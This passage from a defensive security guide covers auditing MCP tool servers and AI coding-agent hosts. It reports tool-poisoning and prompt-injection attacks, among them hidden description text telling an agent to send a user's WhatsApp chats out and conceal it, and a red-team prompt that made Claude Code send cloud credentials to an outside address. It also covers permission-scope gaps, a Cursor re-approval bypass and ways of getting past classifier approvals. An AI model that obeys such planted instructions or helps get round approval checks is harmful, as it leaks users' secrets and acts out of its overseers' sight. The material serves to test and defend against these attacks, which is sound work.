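The available figures for model judges come from a related problem, scanning agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on skills for the agent OpenClaw. The scanner based on a language model did best, finding about 61% of the listings that the study's reference labels marked as suspicious. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings that all three covered. Skills are longer than tool descriptions and often include code, so these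 rates may not carry over. The disagreement is still a good reason not to treat a "scanned" badge as an audit result.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a manual check of the findings from a code and configuration scanner. When a narrow pattern was enough to identify the problem, such as a configuration that doesn't fix a package's version, 79% to 93% of the findings were correct. When the problem depended on how the program later used a value, only 17% to 24% were. Whether a sentence in a tool description is hostile often depends on what the tool is for, so detecting hostile descriptions is probably one of the harder cases.

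### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company has 1,000 tools, 10 of which are poisoned, and uses a scanner that detects 90% of poisoned tools but also flags 5% of clean ones. The scanner will flag 9 of the poisoned tools and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, or about 15%, are real, because clean tools vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

These rates are illustrative. The next table applies measured rates to the same 1,000 tools.

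| Rates from | Detection | False alarms | Real alerts | False alerts | Missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| Scanner by Shaikh and Montaruli | 44.4% | 7.2% | 4 | 71 | 6 | 6% |
| Cisco's scanner, pattern rules only | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2 | 161 | 8 | 1% |
| Word classifier for agent skills | 95.6% | 62.4% | 10 | 618 | 0 | 2% |

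The last row uses figures from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tested detectors on skills from sources that the classifier had not seen in training. None of the detectors combined high detection with few false alarms. Two scanners raised false alarms on about 1% or less of harmless skills but caught 2.5% and 0% of the malicious ones.

The measured rows are only rough guides to a real inventory, because Shaikh and Montaruli counted detection per attack scenario and false alarms per description, Cisco's rates are per session, and the classifier was run on skills. The share of poisoned tools is also a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. If 5.5% of the 1,000 tools were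 poisoned, the illustrative scanner would raise about 50 real alerts and 47 false ones. A company that restricts its agents to a few well-known vendors presumably has a much lower share of poisoned tools.

The six missed tools are a bigger problem than the 71 false alarms. Checking the false alarms takes about six hours at five minutes each, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged descriptions will never see the missed tools. A company with a hundred tools can have someone read every definition in a day or so, using the scanner to decide the order. With thousands of tools that may not be practical, and the company could start with the servers that handle private data or can send data out.

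### Testing with planted markers

In a behavioural test, the assessor observes what the agent does with a tool description instead of judging whether the text looks suspicious. The assessor plants a harmless marker, such as a fake password containing a unique random string, and watches whether the agent sends it anywhere.

1. Set up the host on an isolated machine with the deployed model and settings, the server under test, and a trusted server that can read files and make web requests.
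2. Put the marker in a file that the agent can read but that no test task needs. Log all tool arguments and every attempted network connection.
3. Run ordinary tasks. Some should call the tool under test, and others should need only the trusted server, because Invariant's email attack worked without a call to the hostile tool.
4. Run the same tasks without the server under test, in case the agent opens the file for some unrelated reason.
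5. Search the logs for the marker, and for file reads or recipients that the task didn't require.

One run is not enough to rule out a poisoned description that succeeds only some of the time. If it succeeds in one run out of ten, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of catching it, and thirty have a 96% chance. Even then, the assessor may miss an attack triggered only by a certain date, user or phrase. A test that looks for leaked files will also miss a tool that changes an invoice.

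A test can come back clean because the model did not follow a hidden instruction that the server's tool descriptions do contain. The assessor can repeat the test with a model known to follow poisoned descriptions, which should be more likely to expose such an instruction. The run with the deployed model measures how exposed the company is in practice.

### What controlled experiments have found

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran this kind of test with 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups were agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and the twelfth was OpenAI's API without a framework, used as a baseline. They connected each agent to a benign server with five working tools and to a malicious server, then gave it a harmless task. A planted file held the secret, and a logging web server stood in for the attacker's address.

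Of 9,215 trials with a verdict, 2,113 succeeded, which is 22.9%. The researchers also graded the evidence for each success:

- In 255 trials, the secret reached the logging server.
- In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret.
- In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no web request arrived.

The agent took a step for the attacker in 22.9% of trials and demonstrably leaked the secret in 2.8%. The gap is partly due to the set-up, because many of the calls in the last group went to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded them. In a real attack, the server's operator would already have had the arguments to those calls. The researchers' manual review of 1,259 transcripts supported the automatic verdicts. They also ran the whole experiment twice. The overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of individual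 trials ended differently, which is another reason to repeat a test before passing a server.

The frameworks made little difference on average. Eight of them and the plain interface all fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Three frameworks stood out, for reasons unrelated to the content of descriptions:

- Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied a trusted tool's name.
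- AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted.
- smolagents, at 34.4%, presents tools to the model as program code with comments.

None of the eleven frameworks checks descriptions for hostile instructions. The researchers sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on what the server supplies. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. The company that connects the server therefore has to audit the descriptions itself.

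Finished applications vary more. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on seven hosts. The first tool was a near copy of Invariant's adding tool. The other three were designed to log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and make the agent download and run a script. Of the 28 combinations, the researchers rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Four of the five unsafe ratings were for Cursor. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions when loading them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only in part.

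The paper's summary does not fully match its results. It names Cline as one of the two most secure hosts, although Cline ran the remote script. It reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, which was only partly safe against the logging tool. It also credits Cline with pattern-based detection, but another passage says Cline refused to read the files because of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

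Huang and colleagues also conclude that the host matters more than the model. Their test cannreally separate the two, because the hosts ran different models. Cursor chose among several by default, Gemini CLI ran a Google model and Langflow ran an older Claude. Shaikh and Montaruli varied host and model separately and found far larger differences between models than between hosts, but they tested developers' libraries, not finished products with approval screens. An assessor should test the exact combination of host and model that the company uses. A rating from November 2025 is weak evidence about a host that has been updated many times since.

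In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use "tool poisoning" differently, for a tool whose description matches the user's request so closely that the model picks it over a legitimate tool for the same job. The attack succeeded in all 15 runs on each of three hosts: Claude Desktop, Cursor and an OpenAI set-up with GPT-4.1. The researchers then added two runtime defences. One did not cover this attack, and the other stopped 2 of 45 attempts. Across all the attacks tested, the two defences stopped 28.9% and 17.9% on average. A search for hidden commands would probably miss this kind of poisoning, because every sentence in the description can be about the tool's job. The assessor has to notice that two tools are described as doing the same job and ask why the company needs both.

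Invariant's second kind of attack, in which one tool interferes with another, succeeded in only 6.7% of their runs on Cursor, against 20% on Claude Desktop and 53.3% with OpenAI. The researchers traced Cursor's low rate to a limit on repeated tool calls within one turn. Cursor hadn't detected the attack, so a later version without that limit could fail.

### Do better models make the audit unnecessary?

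In 2025, the choice of model offered little protection against poisoned tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) tested such descriptions among the tools of more than 45 real servers and measured an average attack success rate of 36.5%. Huang and colleagues report that its highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. *MCPTox* counted the tool calls that a model produced without confirming that they ran, so its figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

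The results from July 2026 give the objection real support. These are some of the success rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured, with the same attacks on every model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
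| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Sonnet 5 was more than seven times as resistant as Sonnet 4.5. Shaikh and Montaruli's figures for Anthropic's models run counter to their suggestion that models could become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions. A company whose agents all run on one of the first three models is at much less risk from a crude poisoned description than it was in 2025.

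That protection depends on which model runs, and newer models aren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as its predecessor. Hosts may also switch models to save money or when a service is busy. An assessor who relies on the model's resistance should therefore record which models the host can use and test the least resistant one.

The low rates also come from a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may have seen similar examples in training. The experiment did not include attackers who keep rewriting a description until it works on the target's model. In 4 of its 10 failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway, so a reviewer who stopped reading the transcript at the warning would have wrongly recorded that the model resisted.

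Most trials ended the same way in both full runs, so a low average attack success rate, such as 2%, may come from a few poisoned tool descriptions that work on a model nearly every time, rather than from all of them working occasionally. Such a description stays in the context for every session until somebody removes the server.

Some attacks also work without making the model disobey its instructions. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 refused every direct prompt injection but chose the attacker's tool in all 15 runs when that tool's description fitted the request better. The model had two plausible descriptions and no record of which server the company had approved. A human auditor can check the inventory to see which one was approved.

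## What one approval permits: the always-allow test on Claude Code

A company can approve a server and still leave each employee to decide what its tools may do. For its report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, OX Security tested what one employee's approval permits in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a malicious MCP server first requested access to a harmless file, which the user granted with an "always-allow" permission. The server then requested and received sensitive files without another prompt, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and API keys.

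According to OX's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user grants always-allow. It added that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary (a limit the vendor commits to enforcing).

The first point is fair, since a saved permission exists to prevent further prompts. But the user saw only a harmless file when choosing, and documentation elsewhere doesn't make clear at that moment how much the choice covers. The second point affects how an assessor should read the test. Claude Code was running Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions no other model, so the account can't show which models resist. Newer Claude models followed far fewer poisoned descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment and might well refuse to fetch `.env`. But the permission would be just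 as broad, and an assessor who saw no leak could wrongly record a pass.

The account also doesn't specify which tool the user approved or whether the server was local. An unconfined local server could have opened `.env` itself, but a remote server would have needed the agent to fetch it. The host's approval rules therefore offer more protection against remote servers.

### How Claude Code stores an approval

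The user may not see an approval prompt. Anthropic describes auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. An organisation can turn auto mode off. In manual mode, the user approves an action either once or from then on.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out different rules for different types of tool:

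| Action in manual mode | Needs approval | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Not inside the folder where the session started | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes, apart from a built-in set of read-only commands | Permanently, for that project and command |
| Editing a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

Claude Code's own file tool can therefore read a `.env` file in the project folder without approval. The first prompt in OX's test presumably came from a shell command, the server's tool, or access to a file outside that folder.

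Anthropic gives an example of a permission prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can approve it once, refuse, switch to auto mode, or choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`. The asterisk extends the approval to any arguments after those two words. The project's files define what `npm test` runs, so someone who edits them can change the effect of an approval without changing the command.

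*Permissions Overview*, an unofficial digest of the Claude Code documentation, gives two forms of rule for MCP tools. `mcp__slack__slack_send_message` covers one tool on a Slack server, and `mcp__slack__*` covers all of that server's tools. Neither form restricts the arguments, so if a user saves an approval to send one message, the rule covers later messages to any recipient. An approval for a server's file-reading tool would likewise cover every path, which would explain OX's result.

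Claude Code saves a permanent approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the git repository. The approval applies to future sessions, including those in the repository's other worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same project. Permissions can also be shared through a second file, `.claude/settings.json`. According to Anthropic, everyone who clones a repository containing that file gets the same permissions, so one developer's choice can take effect on a colleague's machine.

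### Checks on a first approval

Monitoring for later changes can't replace these checks. In a study covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, OX reported that 82% of the MCP servers it flagged were already malicious in the first version it observed.

The assessor can run all the checks with two harmless practice servers on an isolated machine. Each server offers `read_note`, which takes a path, and `send_note`, which takes a recipient and a text. The assessor records the host's version and permission mode, then openly asks the model to make each call, as a user would. Even a cautious model has little reason to refuse such a request, so the result depends on the host's permission rules.

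To check what the prompt shows, the assessor repeats the `update_ticket` test with a long note to a test address, expanding every collapsed field before refusing. To pass, the prompt must also show the recipient and identify the correct server of the two. For a remote server, it should show the server's address or a name that the inventory links to that address. Cursor's dialog in the Invariant Labs demonstration would have failed because it left out the private key. Even a complete prompt cannot show where the server's operator sends the data next.

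**What the grant covers.** The assessor chooses always-allow when the agent calls `read_note` on `notes/a.txt`, then changes one thing at a time:

| Next call | Meaning if no prompt appears |
|---|---|
| The same tool and file | The host has saved the approval |
| The same tool on `notes/b.txt` | The approval extends to other files |
| The same tool on a `.env` file with a fake password | The approval extends to secrets |
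| `send_note` on the same server | The approval extends to other tools |
| `read_note` on the second server | The host may be matching only the tool's name |

Claude Code passes the check if each of the last three calls produces a new prompt. The company should settle the second row in its policy before the test. Claude Code will probably fail on `.env`, because the rule forms above don't allow a rule for an MCP tool to specify a path.

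The company can add an "ask" rule for the tool, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. It can also use a pre-execution hook, a script that the host runs before an action, to inspect the path and block `.env` while leaving the notes readable. Glow's researcher told Help Net Security that many coding agents already support such hooks. The assessor then repeats the third call to confirm that the remedy works.

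To test how long an approval lasts, the assessor repeats the approved call in a new task, after restarting the host, and again the next day. The check passes if the approval's duration matches the prompt or the documentation and is within the company's own limit. A permanent approval can match the documentation and still break a policy that requires a review every three months. Whether an approval should survive a change to the tool needs its own test.

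To check whether the approval carries over, the assessor tries the same call in an unrelated project, in a second worktree of the first project, and in a fresh clone under another user's account. The setup passes if Claude Code prompts in the unrelated project and every rule that takes effect in the worktree or the clone has a named approver. Shared rules can be acceptable, since a security team may want to distribute them, but a rule that reached twenty laptops because somebody committed a settings file without review would fail.

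The assessor also checks whether the user can list and revoke the approval. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists each permission rule and the settings file it comes from. The assessor finds the new rule there and compares the list with the files on disk, including `~/.claude.json`, where Claude Code keeps trust decisions for each project. The assessor then deletes the rule and repeats the call, first in the open session and then in a new one. The check passes if the list was complete and both calls produce a prompt. Deleting a host's rule doesn't cancel an OAuth token that the user granted on a consent screen, so the user has to revoke the token separately.

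The evidence for all five checks consists of the screenshots, the server logs, and copies of the settings files before and after each change, with any secrets removed.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A host needs consent before it starts a local server, because the SDK runs the command in the configuration entry before it can check whether the program is an MCP server. Anyone who can write the entry can therefore run any program with the host's permissions.

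In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical, systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's official SDKs. OX ran commands on six live production platforms and listed flaws in ten products, three of which it marked as patched. The title's figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable installations, so the six platforms and the individual flaws are much firmer evidence.

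OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem once for every product built on the SDKs. The SDKs could start only programs declared in a manifest or commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. It argued that this transport is meant to start programs, that developers must check any input that reaches the command, and that a user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file.

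Anthropic's argument is convincing for a developer who adds a server to their own laptop. That developer could type the same command into a terminal, so the SDK gives them no new power. The argument is much weaker when somebody else supplies the command. In Agent Zero and Langchain-Chatchat, two of the listed products, an attacker could enter a command through the web interface without logging in, so no user had permitted anything. In the code editor Windsurf, text planted by an attacker caused a command to run without any action by the user.

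OX's case also has weak points. In its post, OX lists both Windsurf and Cursor under zero-click attacks, then describes Windsurf as the only editor where the attack needed no user interaction. Anthropic's point about permission still partly holds for the other editors, including Claude Code. OX also found that Copilot gave an explicit warning, while Windsurf gave none.

An approved list of commands would also protect less than it seems to. One of OX's ten findings is a bypass of such a list in a product called Upsonic, using the arguments of `npm` and `npx`. Many local servers start through `npx`, so blocking it would block them too, and a list that allowed it would also have to restrict its arguments.

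An assessor doesn't have to decide whether the SDK is defective. Whichever side is right, a company is exposed if an outsider, or text that an outsider wrote, can change the command in one of its products. This test uses a command that does nothing except create an empty marker file:

1. Ask the agent to add a local server with that command to its own configuration. Read any prompt and refuse.
2. Put the same entry in a practice repository, clone it, open the folder in the host, and refuse each prompt.
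3. If a web application lets people configure servers, submit the entry without logging in and again from an ordinary user's account.
4. Look for the marker file after each attempt.
5. Repeat the first two steps, this time approving, and note exactly what the prompts showed.

The check passes if the marker appears only after someone authorised to add servers has given approval, having first seen the full command and its arguments rather than just a friendly server name.

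The second step covers a problem that Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described in May 2026. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started the servers defined in a project as soon as the user agreed to trust its folder. All four defaulted to trust, so pressing Enter once in a hostile repository could run the attacker's command. Claude Code's dialog asked about the folder without mentioning MCP, while Gemini CLI's warned about the project's servers.

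According to Anthropic's current security documentation, Claude Code shows a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json` file, but some sessions skip it. Adversa AI also pointed out that a repository can include settings, such as `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, that approve servers in advance. The assessor should run the second step with and without that setting in each kind of session the company uses, because a pass in an interactive terminal may not hold for an automated build.

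### How carefully people read prompts

All these checks assume that somebody reads the prompt, which Anthropic's usage data gives reason to doubt. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic post quoted in *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic called this approval fatigue, and it appeared within weeks.

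The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often people approve harmful requests. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably legitimate, and a careful user would approve them. If users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts and 5 of the 1,000 are harmful, the refusals could include all 5 or none. To tell which, an evaluator would have to identify the harmful requests and count how many of them users refused.

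A company can measure how often employees refuse a suspicious request by planting one, much as some companies send their staff fake phishing emails. With management's permission, the assessor has the agent request approval for something plainly unrelated to the employee's task, such as sending a practice file to an unknown address. The practice server logs any approval but sends nothing. If 12 of 20 employees refuse, the refusal rate is 60%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Employees who have heard about the exercise will probably read requests more carefully for a while, so the measured rate may be higher than usual.

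Even users who read requests carefully make mistakes when an attacker can try repeatedly. A user who refuses 80% of harmful requests has a 67% chance of approving at least one of five, if the decisions are independent. Trail of Bits, a security company, described human reviewers coming to approve requests without scrutiny.

Anthropic's main remedy was to reduce the number of prompts. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to confine commands. The agent may read files and write inside its workspace, but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Nate's employer, Zuplo, sells MCP gateways, and the post uses these results to argue for them, but the figures come from Anthropic.

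Having a model approve actions instead of the user also reduces prompts, but it changes the error rate. Auto mode lets through roughly 17% of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when they made a hundred attempts and adapted as they went. An assessor who finds auto mode switched on should record that a classifier gives most of the approvals, and not describe them as user consent.

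In some attacks, the user wants the agent to proceed. During an exercise at Anthropic, a red team tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt the team had written, which instructed the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Another approval prompt would have gone to someone who already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment, such as blocking the outgoing request, would stop such an attack.

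A check that passes whenever a prompt appears would reward the wrong design. A host that interrupts a developer 200 times would pass, while one that confines the agent and interrupts 32 times might score lower because it allows some actions silently. The record should still include whether a prompt appears, because without one the user has no chance to refuse, but it should also include the number of prompts in an ordinary working day.

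The assessor can then test what happens when a careless user approves everything. On the isolated machine, the assessor puts a fake password in a `.env` file, asks the agent to send it to a test address, and accepts every prompt. The check passes if the password never reaches that address and the assessor can identify from the logs which control stopped it. If the model refuses, the assessor runs the commands to send the password directly inside the agent's environment, because a refusal leaves the controls outside the model untested.

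Some of Claude Code's limits will fail this test if they are the only protection. The limit on reading and writing outside the project folder is a permission prompt, and an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. A rule that denies `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, matches the command as written, so the agent could send the same request with another program. Anthropic recommends the sandbox's network isolation when a company needs enforcement that doesn't depend on a command's wording. That isolation covers shell commands, but an MCP server may have its own route to the internet, so the assessor should repeat the test through `send_note`.

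## Approval after a change: the Cursor flaw and Corelight's pinned server

Until July 2025, a Cursor user who approved a project's MCP server also unknowingly approved any later change to that server's configuration entry. In *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security company Check Point, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain how an attacker could exploit this.

A project can carry its own MCP configuration file, which Cursor processes each time somebody opens the project. Each entry has a name, a command and optional arguments. Cursor showed a prompt for a new entry, but it stored the user's approval under the entry's name and never checked whether the command was still the same. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

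1. The attacker, who can write to a shared repository, commits an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the entry's name.
4. Cursor runs the new command without a prompt when the colleague's copy syncs, and again every time the colleague reopens the project.

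In the researchers' demonstration, the new command opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Reading the prompt carefully would not have helped the colleague, because the command it showed was harmless.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the public record of the vulnerability, lists all versions before 1.3 as affected and rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needs write access either to the user's active branches of a repository with an approved server, or to files on the user's machine. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), describes the same two routes. A contractor or anyone holding a stolen repository token could therefore use the flaw, but a stranger could not. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment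 on 4 August 2025 that recorded no exploitation.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the vulnerability, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers an approval prompt.

The new prompt covers the configuration entry, but probably not the files the entry runs. If an entry runs `node tools/server.js` from the repository, someone can rewrite that script without changing the entry. An assessor should list the files each approved command runs and check who can edit them.

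### A description that changes on the second start

A server's operator can also change the tool definitions without changing the configuration. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* demonstrates this with an agent connected to a trusted server for the user's WhatsApp messages and a second server that offers a "random fact of the day".

According to the readme for Invariant Labs' published code, *mcp-injection-experiments*, the second server offers a harmless tool the first time the host loads it and a malicious one the second time. The new description includes instructions about the WhatsApp server, telling the agent to put the list of the user's chats from an earlier call into a message and to hide this from the user. Invariant Labs says an attacker could obtain the user's entire chat history this way.

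Some clients show a tool's description when the user first connects the server, but in this attack the first description is harmless. An assessor who saved the tool list only on the day of installation would also have missed the attack, so the capture has to include at least one restart.

Current hosts may still accept such a change silently. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), a vendor's blog post, cites a July 2026 study in which none of eight techniques caused a client to ask for approval again after a description changed. The figure is second-hand and comes from a company with a product to sell, so an assessor shouldn't assume it holds for a particular host, which takes perhaps an hour to test directly.

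### How a definition digest works

A host or gateway can detect a changed definition by comparing it with the approved one. A definition digest makes this comparison quick. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the fields. The safest starting point is the whole tool object, because the host may pass any part of it to the model. Leave a field out only after confirming that the host neither shows it to the model nor acts on it.
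2. Put the fields in a fixed order. The order of keys in a JSON object has no meaning, so a server can return the same definition as two different strings of text. Sorting the keys at every level and using the same spacing removes that difference.
3. Hash the result. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns text of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters.
4. Store the digest with the server's identity, the full text, the approver's name and the date. An unconfined local server can edit the user's files, so the company should keep the record where the server cannot write.
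5. Compare digests whenever the client receives a tool list, before the host adds any of it to the model's context.

This script prints a digest for each tool, assuming the saved file contains the `tools` array from the server's response:

```python
import hashlib, json, sys

tools = json.load(open(sys.argv[1], encoding="utf-8"))
for tool in sorted(tools, key=lambda t: t["name"]):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
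    print(tool["name"], hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
```

A standard pair of test sentences shows what happens when one word changes:

| Text | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `d7a8fbb307d78094` |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | `e4c4d8f3bf76b692` |

Changing "keyword" to "customer" in the description of `search_tickets` would alter that tool's digest just as completely. The digest doesn't show whether the edit was one letter or a page of new instructions, so the reviewer also needs the old and new text side by side.

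The script leaves lists in their original order. Sorting them would prevent some unnecessary alerts, but the order of permitted values might influence which one the model picks. The assessor also needs separate digests for the server's general instructions and its launch entry, and should compare the list of tool names to catch added or missing tools. Some products automate part of this. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Supply Chain Security* describes mcp-warden, which records a server's declared tools and checks for changes whenever a development team builds its software.

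Many systems treat the first version they receive as the approved one. This is called trust on first use. SSH users, for example, accept a machine's key once and get a warning if it later changes. This method misses a server whose description was hostile from the beginning, because its digest stays the same. OX found that 82% of the servers it flagged were malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that this is more common than a server turning malicious later. The company should therefore compute the digest from the text a reviewer read, then check that the host received the same text on its first connection.

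### Harmless edits

Most changes to a definition are presumably innocent. A vendor might correct a spelling mistake, add an example or translate a sentence, and each edit alters the digest. At the extreme, Cursor prompts for approval even when the only change is an added space. This is secure, but it adds to the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed among its users.

Sorting keys and normalising the spacing between them prevents alerts about formatting changes. Small edits inside a description are much harder to ignore safely, because deleting "not" from "do not send" is also a small edit. Browsers avoid many prompts by asking again only when an extension's update needs more permissions, but that rule would miss a poisoned description, which needs no extra permissions.

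A company can have one person review each change for all users, which reduces interruptions without ignoring any change. The support team's ticket server has 14 users. If its vendor edits two descriptions a month, asking every user produces 28 prompts, while a central review produces 2. The reviewer also has more time than a support worker who is handling a complaint. The host or gateway blocks the changed tool until the review is finished, which may be inconvenient if the vendor releases an update on a Friday evening.

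If a developer puts today's date or the user's current projects into a tool's description, the digest will differ every day or for every user. The company can ask the developer to return that information as a tool result instead. Excluding the whole description from the digest would stop the alerts, but the server's operator could then write anything there without triggering one.

### Signed definitions and attested servers

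A digital signature can show who issued a definition. The publisher signs it with a private key, and the host verifies the signature with a matching public key that the company already trusts. This would help with the expired domains that OX found, because someone who bought one would not have the previous operator's key. However, a dishonest publisher can still sign a poisoned definition.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes signing a document about the server instead. The server's operator publishes this small document at a fixed web address. It states the server's identity, publisher, version and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that a trusted key signed the document and that the key's owner is allowed to vouch for that level of sensitivity. If the document lists permitted hostnames, the server's hostname must be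 among them. The company also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server, and the host refuses calls to any other tool before sending a request.

The signature does not cover the tool definitions, so an operator could rewrite every description and the signature would remain valid. Metere acknowledges that the check applies only at admission, and he leaves later changes to a separate monitor that records each tool when it first appears. The signed identity lets that monitor attach each record to a verified server, so an impostor cannot supply the first version. The list of permitted tools blocks new tools but not changes to the descriptions of existing ones.

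Metere works for Enclawed, which ships the system, and he reports that it rejected all 27,025 altered tool names and 14,378 forged documents that a language model generated. A correct implementation would reject any number of such attempts, because the host accepts only exact tool names and the model had no signing key. These tests don't show how the system handles changed descriptions.

According to Metere, public MCP servers do not yet publish these documents. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, lists the proposal as a draft. It also lists the meaning of a change notification after approval as an open question, with nobody assigned to lead the work. The group has yet to decide, among other things, whether such a change should count as an ordinary new version, a reason for re-approval or a security event. Until it does, each host's developer chooses how to treat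 the change.

### Corelight's 15 sets of dependencies

A digest of the launch entry can stay the same while the code it launches changes. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports on a study by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. An administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab ran one fixed release of an MCP server for five weeks. Nobody changed the configuration, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages its code needs). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP SDK and the libraries for cryptography and login tokens.

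Corelight's configuration entries pinned servers to exact versions by naming a release tag, a package version or a Git commit. They started the servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages. The developers of one community server had supplied a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency, but `uvx` skipped it and used the package's looser list of requirements. It then selected about 60 packages afresh from PyPI, the public Python registry, whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

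The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached copy rather than a new build. The cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every couple of days.

Hijacked packages make this risky. An attacker's release may stay in a registry for only minutes or hours, but a machine that rebuilds during that time will be affected. Suppose a hijacked release is available for six hours and each machine rebuilds once every 48 hours. One machine has a 12.5% chance of installing it. With 20 machines that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs it is 93%. Machines in the same office may well rebuild at similar times, which would lower that figure.

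One such attack occurred in June 2026, when a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm on PyPI hit MCP-themed packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. An attack on Corelight's workstation could have had serious consequences, because the servers had access to the firewall and ten other management systems and connected to them over 1,600 times in a single week. But Help Net Security does not report that any of the 15 sets contained malicious code. The study measured how often an attacker would have had an opportunity.

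Lagermann then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and the lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry. Some do this at every launch, others only during installation or when a container image is built. The 23 servers therefore share a weakness, but not all of them change as often as the one in the lab. The sample wasn't random, so 66% is a poor estimate for MCP servers in general. Lagermann added that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server, which is suggestive but depends on whom he talks to.

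### Freezing the code, and what it costs

Corelight next froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the following two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and every installed package list matched the one from installation day.

When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security. Freezing a server protects a company from later hijacked releases, but known vulnerabilities remain until someone updates the frozen code.

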